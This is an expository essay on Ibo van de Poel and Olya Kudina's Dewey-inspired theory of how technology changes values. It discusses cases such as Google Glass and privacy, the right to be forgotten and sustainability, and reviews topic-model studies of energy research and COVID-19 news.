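# Ibo van de Poel's pragmatist theory of value change

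## What does van de Poel mean by a value, and what does he take from Dewey?

Ibo van de Poel is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. His pragmatist theory of value change treats values such as privacy, justice and sustainability as tools for recognising and dealing with moral problems. People alter these tools or make new ones when situations arise in which the existing ones work poorly. Much of the theory comes from the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952), a leading figure in pragmatism, the school that judges ideas by how they work in practice.

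The theory is relevant to a practical problem in engineering. In approaches such as value-sensitive design, engineers are meant to take moral values into account from the start of a project. But they can only design for the values they know, and technologies last a long time. Somebody planning a coal-fired power station in 1960 would have thought about cost, reliability and safety. The station could still be running forty years later, when people also judged it by its sustainability.

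Van de Poel set out the theory with Olya Kudina, another philosopher at TU Delft, in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022). The paper came out of the Value Change project, funded by the European Research Council, and early versions date from two Dutch conferences in November 2019. Kudina wrote most of the section on technological cases, and van de Poel wrote most of the rest, including the account of Dewey and the definition of value.

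There was fairly little philosophical work on value change to build on. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, finds plenty of work on changes in norms and in morality at large but almost none on changes in values, with Dewey as the main exception. Steinert suggests two reasons for this gap. If "value" means what somebody likes, then change is trivial, as when a person who loves chocolate ice cream goes on a diet and stops loving it. If it means the worth of things, change can seem to be only a matter of how many valuable things exist, such as one more or one fewer beautiful picture.

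### Dewey on valuing and evaluation

Dewey wrote less about values than about valuation, a word he used for two activities. *Valuing*, which he also calls prizing, is a direct reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, it has more to do with movement than with feeling. An infant, for example, turns towards a voice or swats at a fly with no idea of what it is valuing. *Evaluation*, or appraisal, begins when somebody asks whether a thing deserves that reaction. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who eats ice cream out of habit, gets stomach aches and works out that she cannot digest lactose. She imagines giving up ice cream, taking pills or buying a lactose-free kind, and chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes as good as ordinary ice cream and pills are a bother. Evaluation has changed what she wants, and she knows why she wants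 it.

In *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey explained why valuing cannot replace evaluation. "The fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability", he wrote. Somebody who calls a thing satisfying reports a fact about it, while somebody who calls it satisfactory claims that it meets certain conditions and predicts that it will continue to meet them, or in Dewey's phrase, that it "will do".

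Dewey argued against two views. One held that values are eternal and that people know them through reason or revelation. The other, held by the empiricists of his day, equated a thing's value with somebody's enjoyment of it. Dewey agreed with the empiricists that value has to do with desire and enjoyment, but he objected that their view makes one liking as good as another. That leaves no grounds for cultivating particular tastes, though even the empiricists thought people should cultivate some. He thought eternal values were too remote to tell anyone what to do. In practice, he argued, they get their content from an institution or dogma that already has social standing, and appealing to them then shields it from criticism.

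Evaluation covers ends as well as means. In *Dewey's moral philosophy*, Welchman (2010) gives the example of a mariner who sees a storm ahead and decides to make for a port. The port becomes what Dewey calls an *end in view*, a provisional aim that organises what the mariner does next. The safest port would mean a long delay and financial penalties. Another is less safe but would mean a shorter delay. The home port also brings penalties but lets the crew see their families. The mariner can weigh these ends against each other because reaching port is also a means of continuing the voyage, which is itself a means to further ends.

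Learning what the means involve can also lead someone to give up the end. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to reach across is narrow, her balance is bad, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She decides the lake is not so attractive after all. For this reason, Dewey refused to treat the distinction between instrumental values (good for something else) and final values (good for their own sake) as fixed, though he allowed that people can draw it and that it sometimes matters.

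The standard objection is that the chain of means and ends must stop somewhere. If every end is a means to something further, then either there is some ultimate good or people's raw likings settle the matter, and Dewey denied both. The walker turns back because she does not want to get hurt, and she never examines that wish. Dewey conceded that any deliberation takes some prizings for granted, since otherwise nothing would guide it, but he held that a person can appraise any of them later. This seems largely right as a description of how people deliberate. It is less clear whether it gives them reason to trust the outcome, and van de Poel's theory faces the same difficulty in justifying a change in values.

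### Three notions of value

Dewey used the word "value" for several things, which van de Poel and Kudina sort into three kinds. *Immediate value* is what valuing produces, such as a liking or a sense of unease. Dewey thought there could be no theory of it because it simply occurs.

*Value as the result of inquiry* is something that a reflective judgement brings about in a particular case. Dewey meant "brings about" literally, because he thought a practical judgement includes doing what it recommends. The value therefore lies in the dessert that the woman can now eat without pain, and her having an opinion about lactose-free ice cream would not be enough to produce it.

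A *generalized value* is an abstract idea, such as health or privacy, that people form from many past judgements and bring to new cases as a hypothesis. In *Dewey's Theory of Values*, McDonald illustrates this with Dewey's own example of health. People form the general idea of health by dealing with one disease after another, then use it as a tool to investigate the next case, without it ever becoming an absolute standard.

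This three-way sorting simplifies Dewey somewhat. In a 1922 article he counted six meanings of value, because he split each of the three into an isolated version and a version that contributes to something else. McDonald has a different emphasis and reads value in Dewey as primarily a quality that anything may have.

### From an unsettled situation to a resolved one

The three notions enter at different points in what Dewey called *inquiry*, which he thought followed the same general pattern in science and everyday life. His 1938 definition, which Brown quotes in *The Concept of "Situation" in John Dewey's Logic and Philosophy of Science*, describes inquiry as "the controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation" into one whose elements form a unified whole. By a situation, Dewey meant the whole context in which people meet an object or event.

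An *indeterminate situation* is unsettling or incomplete before anyone can say what is wrong. For example, when a person has felt unwell for some weeks, immediate value is the unease that prompts them to look further. In *The Supremacy Of Method*, another chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey placed the uncertainty in the situation itself, which may still turn out well or badly, and not only in the person's feelings. Brown adds that, on Dewey's view, people can be mistaken about whether they are in an indeterminate situation.

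Inquiry proper starts when somebody works out what the problem is, which turns the indeterminate situation into a *problematic situation*. Van de Poel and Kudina keep the two terms strictly apart, but usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already calls a situation problematic when a habit fails and a person does not know what to do. Generalized values help with the diagnosis because they suggest what to look for. But on van de Poel and Kudina's account, people can feel that something is wrong without relying on a value, which leaves room for trouble that they cannot describe using any existing value.

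People then try a solution that has worked in similar cases, reinterpreting it for the current one. If it fails, they may revise the solution or their understanding of the problem, as a doctor might change the treatment or question the diagnosis. If it works, the situation is resolved, or "determinate" in Dewey's vocabulary. Value as the result of inquiry arises at this stage, because the action has produced a good that did not exist before.

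### Values as evaluative devices

Van de Poel and Kudina define values as "evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences" and that people in a society share to some extent.

The word *evaluative* distinguishes values from rules. Philosophers separate evaluative claims, about what is good or bad, from deontic claims, about what somebody ought to do. Steinert gives "The wooden frame looks good" as an example of an evaluative claim and "you should not kill" as an example of a deontic one. People use a value like privacy to judge states of affairs, and although it may suggest an action, it does not prescribe one.

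The word *devices* is the pragmatist part. Van de Poel and Kudina regard values as human creations with certain functions, whereas an older tradition saw them as eternal truths. One can ask how well a device works and for what, and a device that worked in one setting may be useless in another.

Values *carry over* in that they result from earlier judgements and serve as standards for later ones, so a liking that lasts for only one meal is not a value. Because values are *shared*, they give people a common starting point for interpreting something new, even when those people disagree about what a value means or have had very different experiences. Van de Poel and Kudina say that values are shared "to some extent" but set no threshold for how many people must share one, which makes it hard to say exactly when a new value has arrived.

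They say that they do not aim to be consistent with everything in Dewey. Their main departure is that they call only generalized values "values" and call the rest valuings and judgements. Dewey, by contrast, thought it proper in *The Construction Of Good* to reserve the word for what has passed reflective judgement. He also held that a definition supplies only the conception of a value and that the value itself comes about when people act on that conception, so by his standard privacy as a general idea is not yet a value.

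There is still a good reason for the swap. It only makes sense to say that something has changed if it lasts from one situation to the next, and the good that an action brings about in one case does not last. Generalized values do, and their changes are worth explaining. Likings may last too, but changes in them are the trivial kind that Steinert mentions.

### What people use values for

Van de Poel and Kudina list five functions of values in an inquiry. They illustrate one with the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which warned people who had been near an infected person. The same example can also illustrate the other four.

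Suppose that people feel uneasy about installing such an app. The value of privacy helps them to *discover what is morally at stake* by drawing their attention to the record of who met whom and to who holds it. Their situation then changes from indeterminate to problematic. They cannot apply the value mechanically, because they have to work out what privacy amounts to when a phone logs its owner's encounters.

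Privacy also helps them *evaluate* the options. It counts against a central database of everybody's contacts, but it does not decide the judgement alone. People will also care about health, and such a database may be more useful to those who track the epidemic.

Van de Poel and Kudina themselves use the example to discuss *guidance for action*. Privacy suggests a design in which the app stores its information locally and uses Bluetooth to register who has been close to whom, but it doesn't determine that design. To get from "privacy is good" to a particular architecture, designers also have to reason about who may know what.

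Once the app is running, people use privacy to *judge whether the trouble is over*. Local storage may settle it. If the unease persists, say because employers start asking to see the phone, then either the design was wrong or people had understood privacy too narrowly. Van de Poel and Kudina call this judgement holistic because it covers the situation and the value together. An obvious worry is that people who may revise the value they judge by can always declare success. This is limited, at least partly, because a new definition of privacy will not by itself stop employers from asking for the phone.

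Finally, values help to *justify* a choice. A health ministry can defend the Bluetooth design by appealing to privacy, which connects its decision with earlier judgements that many people share, for instance about medical records. On this account, privacy supports the decision by fitting with those judgements and need not be an unchanging foundation for them. It is harder to say whether a tool can justify a moral judgement in this way.

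### The contrast with Schwartz

Psychologists often mean something else by a value. In the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's influential theory, values are broad goals that guide people across situations, and there are ten basic ones: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz traces them to needs that every human group has to meet, including biological needs and the need to coordinate with others. Because these needs are universal, the list is too, but the relative importance of the ten values varies between people and countries and can change over time.

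On such a theory, no new basic value can appear. A survey that uses Schwartz's list would record growing concern for the environment as a rise in universalism, which already covers the protection of nature. Van de Poel and Kudina would say that people had acquired a new tool. They accept that values can gain or lose importance, but think that values can also change in other ways.

Schwartz and van de Poel disagree partly because they use the word "value" differently. Schwartz is asking what motivates people, and those motives can stay fixed while the ideas people use to judge things change. The changing ideas are more useful for a designer to study, because a designer can't tell from a list of ten motives whether privacy on a phone means control over one's data or freedom from being watched. Defining values as tools that people make implies almost directly that people can remake them, but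 it doesn't show that any value has changed. Establishing a case of what van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism, adaptation or emergence takes evidence about that case.

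## How do new situations change values?

Van de Poel and Kudina argue that technology changes values mainly by putting people in situations where their existing values guide them poorly. A new device creates an indeterminate situation, and people react with unease. If that reaction conflicts with a generalized value, such as the accepted idea of privacy, people start an inquiry in which they may revise the value or come up with a new one.

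The conflict matters because when people's reaction agrees with their generalized values, they can simply apply the values they have. For example, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) write in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that the software carmakers used to evade emissions tests made people indignant but not morally uncertain. People could condemn it without a new idea of honesty.

The process has an objective and a subjective part. Technologies can create indeterminate situations regardless of what people want or believe, and whether a proposed solution works depends largely on the outside world. But no inquiry starts unless somebody feels that something is wrong, which is partly a matter of psychology. A technology can therefore change values only indirectly, by creating conditions in which people may begin an inquiry. The result depends on how they interpret their situation,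 so the same device could change values in one country but not in another.

Whether a situation is indeterminate is hard to separate from whether anybody notices it. If an indeterminate situation feels unsettling by definition, it is odd to say that one exists while everybody is at ease. Van de Poel and Kudina can reply with Dewey's view that the uncertainty lies in the situation, whether or not anybody notices it. Technology can also affect who notices. The historical cases in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (2025) suggest that it sometimes makes morally important things visible and sometimes hides them.

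A solution can start the process again. Suppose a manufacturer adds a recording light to its camera glasses so that bystanders know when somebody is filming. If some wearers cover the light with tape, bystanders who had learned to trust it have a new problem. Van de Poel and Kudina expect such cycles to be common, and not only with technology. Like Dewey, they think the process probably never ends.

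### Four slices of bread

In their main example, which doesn't involve technology, Jane is very hungry and about to have lunch with her brother Bob, but there are only four slices of bread. Her immediate reaction is to want all four. But she already holds the value of justice, which counts against taking them all. On reflection, she finds that she is hungrier than Bob and that in his place she would have been satisfied with one slice, so she concludes that she can take three.

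Jane's case is an example of *value dynamism*, because she has reinterpreted justice for one lunch without changing the general idea of justice. Van de Poel and Kudina add that it would make sense for her to ask Bob, and they are mainly interested in inquiries that people carry out together.

Now suppose that Jane keeps finding cases, with bread and other goods, where dividing by need seems fairer than dividing equally, and that other people reach similar conclusions. The general meaning of justice may then shift from equal shares to shares in proportion to need, which would be *value adaptation*. The two views may also coexist, with some people holding one and some the other, or with everybody knowing both and using whichever suits the case.

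To illustrate *value emergence*, van de Poel and Kudina imagine a society that has no value of justice or sharing. Whoever has food keeps it, and the others get angry. Because people sometimes have food and sometimes go without, they may find that sharing works better. At first sharing is only a *proto-value*: people have worked it out in particular inquiries but do not yet carry it from one situation to the next or hold it in common. It becomes a generalized value if such situations keep coming up and other people arrive at something similar.

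The story depends largely on different people having the bread at different times. If the same family always had it, that family would have much less reason to see sharing as a solution, and the others' anger might only lead it to lock up its food. The example also departs from the general mechanism because inquiry begins with a clash between two people's immediate reactions, as there is no generalized value of justice for either reaction to conflict with.

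Dynamism leaves the generalized value unchanged, so by van de Poel and Kudina's own definition it is not a change in values. It makes more sense as a possible first step toward adaptation, because a reinterpretation that starts with one case may later spread to others. But then nobody can tell at the time whether dynamism or adaptation is happening.

### Google Glass and privacy

Google Glass, released in 2013, was a pair of internet-connected glasses with a camera. It displayed digital information over the wearer's view. Google took privacy to mean control over one's information and promised wearers that control. This did little for the people around them, who could not tell whether a wearer was filming and became suspicious of Glass on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms.

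Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, examined online discussions of Google Glass to see how people expressed new meanings of privacy. Kudina and Baş (2018), in *'The end of privacy as we know it'*, used Hannah Arendt's political thought to look at privacy in public space. People did not give up on privacy, although the second title is one of the immediate reactions to the device. They connected privacy with how a person forms an identity, the blurring line between remembering and forgetting, and civil inattention, the courtesy of taking little notice of strangers in public.

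Van de Poel and Kudina classify this mainly as dynamism because the new meanings were responses to Glass. They would call it adaptation to the extent that those meanings entered the wider debate about digital technology. Online discussions are good evidence that people proposed new meanings, but they do not show whether the same people used them again when the next device appeared. Finding that out would require a later study of other technologies.

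Jane arrived at one answer, but in the Glass case Nickel and colleagues find several conceptions of privacy existing in parallel, with different consequences. They warn that this can become disruptive when regulators need common norms and cannot find them. The terminology is also unsettled. In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) uses "value dynamism" for almost any way in which technology affects what values mean, from reaffirming an existing meaning to enabling a new one. Glass is a case of dynamism in this broader sense, but the term then no longer indicates whether the change lasted.

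### The right to be forgotten

In Van de Poel and Kudina's view, the early internet rested on the value of remembering everything forever. Over about twenty years, this caused problems that few people had foreseen. A teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photo showing bottles of alcohol. Someone who had served a prison sentence long ago could fail to find work because the conviction came up first in a Google search. People began asking for such material to be removed. In 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Google Spain*, Europe recognised a right to be forgotten.

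Van de Poel and Kudina classify this as adaptation, in which many local reinterpretations added up to a lasting change, but they concede that it might be emergence, or only dynamism. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act of 1974 already allowed people to leave some convictions behind after a certain period, and courts had long weighed the privacy of celebrities against the public's right to know. Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (2025) cites the same example from their paper as an emergent value.

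Whether forgetting counts as an adaptation depends largely on which older value one starts from. It is hard to see it as an adaptation of remembering everything, which is close to its opposite. If one starts from the idea behind the 1974 Act, that people should get a fresh start, extending it from criminal records to search results looks very much like adaptation. If one starts from the celebrity cases, the courts may only have struck an old balance in new circumstances. Adaptation seems the best fit overall, because the change recognisably derives from an older value and applies well beyond any single dispute.

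A legal right is also imperfect evidence of a value, because it concerns what people may demand and so is closer to a rule in van de Poel and Kudina's terms. The value behind this right is presumably that nobody should have to be defined by an old digital record. A court can create such a right even if most people have not changed how they judge these records, so the ruling alone does not establish that the value is widely shared.

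### Sustainability

Worries about the exhaustion of nature are very old. Plato had them, as did Columella, a Roman writer on agriculture, and the term "sustainability" goes back to 1713 and the replenishing of German forests. Until the 1960s, though, people largely thought of economic and technological development as progress. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already damaged that confidence, and the destruction of wildlife by pesticides damaged it further. Television brought pictures of ecological harm into people's homes. In 1987 the Brundtland report, written for a United Nations commission, made sustainable development a global concern. (Van de Poel and Kudina also list the Chernobyl explosion, but it happened only in 1986, too late to have started the change.)

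They treat sustainability as a case of emergence. They see the earlier worries as responses to local trouble that amounted at most to a proto-value. In their view, sustainability became a generalized value only in the twentieth century, when similar problems kept appearing worldwide and no existing value, such as safety or efficiency, was enough to address them alone. The new value addressed a conflict between development and the limits to growth through the idea that development is impossible without conservation.

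Yet they also describe the modern value as adding a global scope to an existing notion of sustainability, which is how one would describe an adaptation. Whether it was an adaptation depends on whether eighteenth-century foresters had a value or only a proto-value. Nobody can settle that without a threshold for how widely people must share a value.

Van de Poel and Kudina say that their cases only roughly correspond to the three processes, which they regard as ideal types. The distinctions are still useful for asking whether a reinterpretation outlasted the situation that prompted it, or whether an apparently new value developed from an older one. The available histories provide only partial answers.

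### Can a value be entirely new?

If people always judge new situations by the values they already have, it is hard to see how they could notice a problem that calls for a value they lack. Van de Poel and Kudina reply that people can feel uneasy without relying on a value, and that the existing values they then try may all fail to resolve the situation. They think this is probably rare, though not inconceivable.

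This seems right for the imagined society without justice, because hunger is enough to make a person angry at somebody who keeps all the bread. Sustainability is less clear, since a person disturbed by the effects of pesticides on birds presumably already cared about birds or health before having any idea of sustainability. But the reply does not require the unease to be free of old values in every case, because people can use old values to form a new one. They cannot easily say when the result stops being an improved version of an old value, so emergence differs from adaptation more by degree than van de Poel and Kudina's diagrams of separate processes suggest.

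### Routines, uncertainty and anomalies

Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, had already drawn on pragmatism to explain how technology disturbs morality. Swierstra thinks of morality as a set of "cold" routines that people take for granted. A new technology can disrupt these and set off "hot" ethical debate, after which new routines may settle. Van de Poel and Kudina see these routines as similar to generalized values. They claim to be more precise about the disruption, because they trace it to a conflict between those values and people's immediate reactions.

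Nickel and colleagues doubt that the disruption of routines explains enough. People may adjust to a new routine as they would to a move from the country to the city, with some difficulty but no moral crisis. A technology can also cause a crisis before it changes any routine, as a chip for selecting the characteristics of one's children might while it was still only a possibility. Van de Poel and Kudina can easily explain a crisis over the chip, since the prospect of it may be enough to cause unease. But they too have trouble explaining why people can adjust to a new routine without a moral crisis.

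Swierstra argues that change usually happens to moral constellations and seldom to individual norms. His account has one advantage over Van de Poel and Kudina's, which follows one value at a time: somebody who studies only privacy could miss a change in how privacy, openness and trust fit together.

*Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (Nickel 2020) focuses on the uncertainty people face when a technology undermines established norms without clearly leading to new ones. They can no longer tell what they owe each other, and Nickel examines whether that is itself a harm. Van de Poel and Kudina agree that people may become uncertain when their values provide no proper response to a new situation, but they do not think value change requires uncertainty, since the tension may appear as a controversy instead.

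Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel make a stronger claim in their joint paper, that there is always a moment of uncertainty when people's moral routines are disrupted. The two positions are compatible if values can change without disruption. Their evidence comes from three medical cases: the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. In the brain death case, mechanical ventilators left it unclear whether some patients were alive or dead, and doctors needed a new concept to describe them. Across the cases, uncertainty appeared first among the people who had to decide whether to use the technology, while people further from that decision tended to take political positions. The three cases were chosen partly because source material was available, so they show that uncertainty can matter but not how often it does.

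Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, compares moral revolutions with Thomas Kuhn's scientific revolutions, in which scientists replace a framework after finding too many anomalies, or results that do not fit it. When local inquiry fails to resolve a tension between people's immediate reactions and a generalized value, Van de Poel and Kudina call that tension a moral anomaly. Their definition is useful because it explains how a technology could produce anomalies.

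Baker also gives a defining role to dissidents, such as the women in nineteenth-century Britain who campaigned for public latrines against Victorian ideas of femininity. Nickel and colleagues object that this emphasis on the campaigners pushes the invention of the flushing toilet into the background. But somebody has to think of new interpretations, since inventions do not supply them. In his later paper, Nickel takes up Baker's example of Jeremy Bentham, who asked in his will for his body to be publicly dissected to change how people saw the medical use of corpses. Van de Poel and Kudina say little about such people.

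### Change without unease

In that later paper, Philip Nickel, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes the most direct challenge to their mechanism. He argues against what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which most people in a society give up one set of values for another, and he adds two other patterns. In *differential* change, groups within a society change in different ways, as when social media users drift towards more extreme values in separate camps. In *emergent* change, people acquire values for a new activity without losing any they had.

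Nickel illustrates emergent change with Jones, an imaginary teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to care about open access and playful online friendships. Jones is too young to have settled values about these things, and his parents do not understand computers. Nothing is wrong at first, and conflict comes later, if at all, when the values of the online world clash with those of other people or other parts of life. The word "emergent" is a little confusing here, because Van de Poel and Kudina ask whether a value descends from an older one in society, while Nickel asks whether it displaces a value the person already held. A value could therefore be new to Jones even if it already existed in society.

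Still, Jones is a difficulty for an account that starts with unease, because he begins with enjoyment. The social media users are also a difficulty, because according to Nickel they do not seem to notice at first that their values have changed. Nickel admits that these patterns still need testing against historical cases, and Jones is fictional. But *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about using robot swarms in emergencies, also allows for changes that become routine without much public debate. For instance, if machines never tire, institutions may come to expect constant readiness and to value prevention more.

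Danaher (2024), in *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption*, explains value change without appealing to a special kind of situation. Societies never fully settle what their values mean or how to rank them, so a small push can be enough to change them. Technology gives that push by making one understanding of a value easier to achieve, or one value easier to pursue than another. Many people, for example, seem willing to give up privacy for convenient digital services. Danaher calls his examples somewhat speculative.

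Costs alone probably do not explain the cases where people had to work out what they were dealing with. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to an earlier paper by Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, argues that moral concepts such as brain death help determine how a technology affects morality. This fits van de Poel and Kudina's emphasis on interpretation, but it does not show that interpretation must begin with unease.

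New indeterminate situations can be one of the main ways in which technology changes values even if some changes happen quietly, without anyone noticing at the time. Van de Poel and Kudina also make the stronger claim that such situations are the primary driver of value change. To support it, they would need to know how common quiet changes are, which is hard to find out because unnoticed changes leave few records.

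## What kinds of value change are there, and what evidence supports them?

Van de Poel (2018) listed five kinds of value change that designers should expect in *Design for value change*, before he and Kudina published their theory. He thought work on value-sensitive design had paid too little attention to what happens to values once people start using a technology. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), including van de Poel, restated the list in *Value Change and Technological Design*.

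A *new value* may emerge in society. Often even the people who built a machine-learning system cannot say why it gave a particular answer. In a 2022 summary of his paper with Kudina, van de Poel called explainability a "(somewhat) new value" that responds to this problem.

An existing value may become *relevant to a technology*. Engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability. Researchers then found that the noise can disturb people living nearby and harm their mental health, so health also became a value to design for.

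The *relative importance* of values may change. Carmakers at first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and only gradually gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists.

People may *conceptualize* a value differently, meaning that their general understanding of it changes. For example, people used to think of privacy more in spatial terms, as having a room of one's own, and now commonly think of it in terms of information and data.

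People may also *specify* a value differently, translating it into different norms and design requirements for a particular technology. When the European Union outlawed battery cages, farmers had to house their hens in other ways. The ban need not mean that anyone changed their mind about what animal welfare is or how much it matters.

### Where the kinds overlap

Van Der Weij and colleagues do not always keep to these distinctions. They call health a "new value" for wind turbines but later list it under relevance. They also say that truth and harm prevention emerged as new values for social media when fake news and political polarization spread there. But truth has a long history as a value, as De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021) point out in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies*. They think new values are relatively rare, whereas Van Der Weij and colleagues write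 that "new values emerge all the time".

Both statements can be true if "new" means new to society in one and new to a technology in the other. It seems better to reserve the word for values that are new to society, since otherwise there is no difference between a new value and a newly relevant one. Under that definition, only the relevance of health and truth has changed. Explainability is harder to classify. People have long expected judges and officials to give reasons for their decisions, so it may be an old value that has become relevant to machines.

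The car example has a similar problem, as Van Der Weij and colleagues acknowledge. If passenger safety and pedestrian safety are separate values, their relative importance has changed, but if safety is a single value, designers now specify it to include people outside the car. The battery cage example may fit two kinds of change as well, because a government that bans a cheap way of keeping hens has probably also decided to give the hens' welfare more weight against cost.

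A change in one value can also come from concern about another. Refrigerator designers once specified safety as the absence of a flammable coolant, which favoured CFCs. After scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer and governments banned CFCs, designers became interested in flammable coolants again. They eventually respecified safety as a low risk of explosion. This was easier to accept because modern refrigerators need far less coolant.

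The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew up an earlier list in 1967, which Nickel takes as a starting point. It includes changes in how people rank values, what they apply them to and what standards they use to measure success, all of which have rough counterparts in van de Poel's list. Rescher also includes the abandonment of values and their redistribution among groups in society. Van de Poel's list includes neither, although a designer would presumably want to know that people were abandoning a value or that only one group had adopted it.

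### What changes and how it changes

According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the aims of the Value Change project include both a taxonomy and mechanisms of value change. The five kinds are a taxonomy of what changes, while dynamism, adaptation and emergence are processes by which change comes about.

Van de Poel and Kudina do not match the two lists. On one plausible reading, new values arise through emergence and new conceptualizations through adaptation, often with dynamism as a first local step. A new specification resembles dynamism because people interpret a value for one technology without changing the value's general meaning. But the fit is imperfect, since dynamism stays within one situation, while a specification such as the ban on battery cages is a lasting rule for a whole industry.

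Changes in a value's importance or relevance fit the three processes less well. Van de Poel and Kudina mention a change in relative importance as a further case, outside those processes. A change in relevance may need only new information. People could see that turbine noise could damage health without rethinking health itself, so one could argue that no value changed and that they only learned something about turbines.

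The theory is therefore most useful for understanding changes in what values mean, but most of the quantitative evidence is about changes in how important values are, which are easier to measure.

### Values in energy research

De Wildt and colleagues tested a hypothesis about each of the five kinds of value change, mainly using scientific articles on energy. Searching only for the names of values could have missed relevant articles. For example, an article about combining the readings of many smart electricity meters may deal with a standard way of protecting households' privacy without using the word "privacy".

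They therefore used *topic models*, programs that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They supplied a few "anchor words" to steer a group towards a particular value, then calculated the share of each year's articles in which that value appeared.

For new values, they expected sustainability to appear in articles on energy policy in the 1980s. It appeared in the 1970s, before authors began using the word "sustainability" in the late 1980s, and by 2020 more than 40% of the articles addressed it. This would fit the idea that people can have a value before they have a name for it. But "renewable" was one of the anchor words, and people in the 1970s also had largely non-environmental reasons to want renewable energy, such as the price of oil. The evidence for the early date is therefore weaker than the evidence for the later growth.

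To study relevance, De Wildt and colleagues looked at several energy technologies, including coal power, wind power, smart grids and electric vehicles. Efficiency and economic viability almost always came up first. Safety and security tended to follow, and justice appeared only in the 2010s. The researchers doubt that all these technologies began to cause injustice at the same time, so this last change may have come from society at large. If so, it would be a poor example of a technology creating the problem that changes a value. The early stages of the pattern are also uncertain because few articles date from those years.

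De Wildt and colleagues tested for changes in the relative importance of values using 21,731 articles on nuclear energy. Economic viability was the most frequent value until the late 1980s, after which safety became more prominent, probably because of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. They had predicted that changing priorities would affect how fast a technology spreads, and fewer new reactors opened from the 1990s onwards, but they stress that they found only a correlation. The United States may have stopped adding new reactors before safety became the main concern. Articles about safety may also have become more common because engineers had found more ways to improve it.

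In two tests, de Wildt and colleagues did examine whether the meaning of a value had changed. In one, they followed eight conceptions of privacy from 1980 to 2020, including bodily, spatial and communicational privacy. Communicational privacy, which concerns the information people transmit, received more attention over time, but the other conceptions did not disappear. In the other, they compared three specifications of safety in nuclear power stations. *Active* safety relies on an operator or an electrical system to shut down the reactor, *passive* safety relies on natural forces such as gravity, and *inherent* safety relies on features such as materials that cannot burn. Passive safety emerged in the late 1980s without replacing the other two, and de Wildt and colleagues conclude that no respecification had taken place as such.

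These results are compatible with the theory, since van de Poel and Kudina allow old and new interpretations to coexist. But they count against the simple view that informational privacy replaced spatial privacy. They also show why changes in meaning are hard to establish from texts. When several meanings are in use throughout, a researcher mostly sees some become more common.

### Values in the pandemic news

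The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers look for much faster changes. In *COVID-19 and Changing Values*, van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro (2022) applied topic modelling to pandemic news from the United States, Britain, South Africa, India, Japan and South Korea. They tracked eleven values: privacy, freedom, democracy, conformity, hedonism, family and belonging, sustainability, socio-economic equality, economic welfare, mental health, and health and safety.

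Their collections had 5,000 articles each for the United States and Britain, 4,296 for South Africa (all from one website), 21,039 for Japan, 47,342 for India and 102,278 for South Korea. The first three covered January to August 2020, and the others ran until January 2021. For a comparison with normal times, they used 91,180 world news articles that Reuters published between January 2016 and March 2020.

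In the Reuters articles, health and safety rose from less than 10% of the news to more than 50% within three months. Democracy, privacy and socio-economic equality fell well below their usual range. In the pandemic news, at least 60% of articles in every country addressed health and safety at the start. The share fell to about 40% between April and June 2020, while most other values became more frequent. Van de Poel and colleagues interpret this as a sudden shock whose long-term effects may be limited.

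Van de Poel and Kudina cite this work as evidence that the relative importance of values changed for a time. But how often the news mentions a value is a poor measure of its importance. As van de Poel and colleagues acknowledge, part of the pattern may arise because an article usually addresses only a few values. When health takes up half the news, other values will probably get less space even if nobody cares less about them.

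How often a value appears in the news also depends on events and on what governments are doing. In the United States, the share of articles addressing socio-economic equality rose from about 10% to around 40% in the summer of 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, though the researchers could not fully separate this value from coverage of Black Lives Matter. Among the four countries with economic data, economic welfare came up more often where the economy had shrunk less. Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that the news reflected how actively governments fought the economic damage. Mental health came up less often during the pandemic, although the share of American adults reporting symptoms of anxiety or depression rose from 11% in early 2019 to 41% in January 2021.

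Some of the word groups look doubtful too. The most prominent terms for conformity include "in order" and "order to", which usually come from the phrase "in order to". Those for privacy include "tracking" and "monitoring", which during a pandemic may refer to the virus. Van de Poel and colleagues checked by hand that the articles assigned to each value addressed it, but the results for conformity and privacy still need more caution than the sharp rise in health and safety.

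By contrast, *Stability or change of public opinion and values during the coronavirus crisis?* (2021) found that values remained largely stable in a Dutch panel. Reeskens and colleagues surveyed people in May 2020 who had answered the European Values Study in 2017. Their political support had increased, as often happens when people rally behind a government in a crisis.

The panel is better evidence about whether people's own values changed, because it followed the same people from before the pandemic. It can't rule out a brief change that had faded by May, and the news study's six countries did not include the Netherlands. The two results need not conflict. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish personal values, which surveys measure, from social values, which people use to justify their behaviour to each other. They think news is better suited to tracing social values.

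If values are tools, how often a value appears in the news probably measures how often people use it in public. People use umbrellas more often in a wet month without caring more about staying dry. Similarly, a surge of articles about health may show only that there was more illness to discuss.

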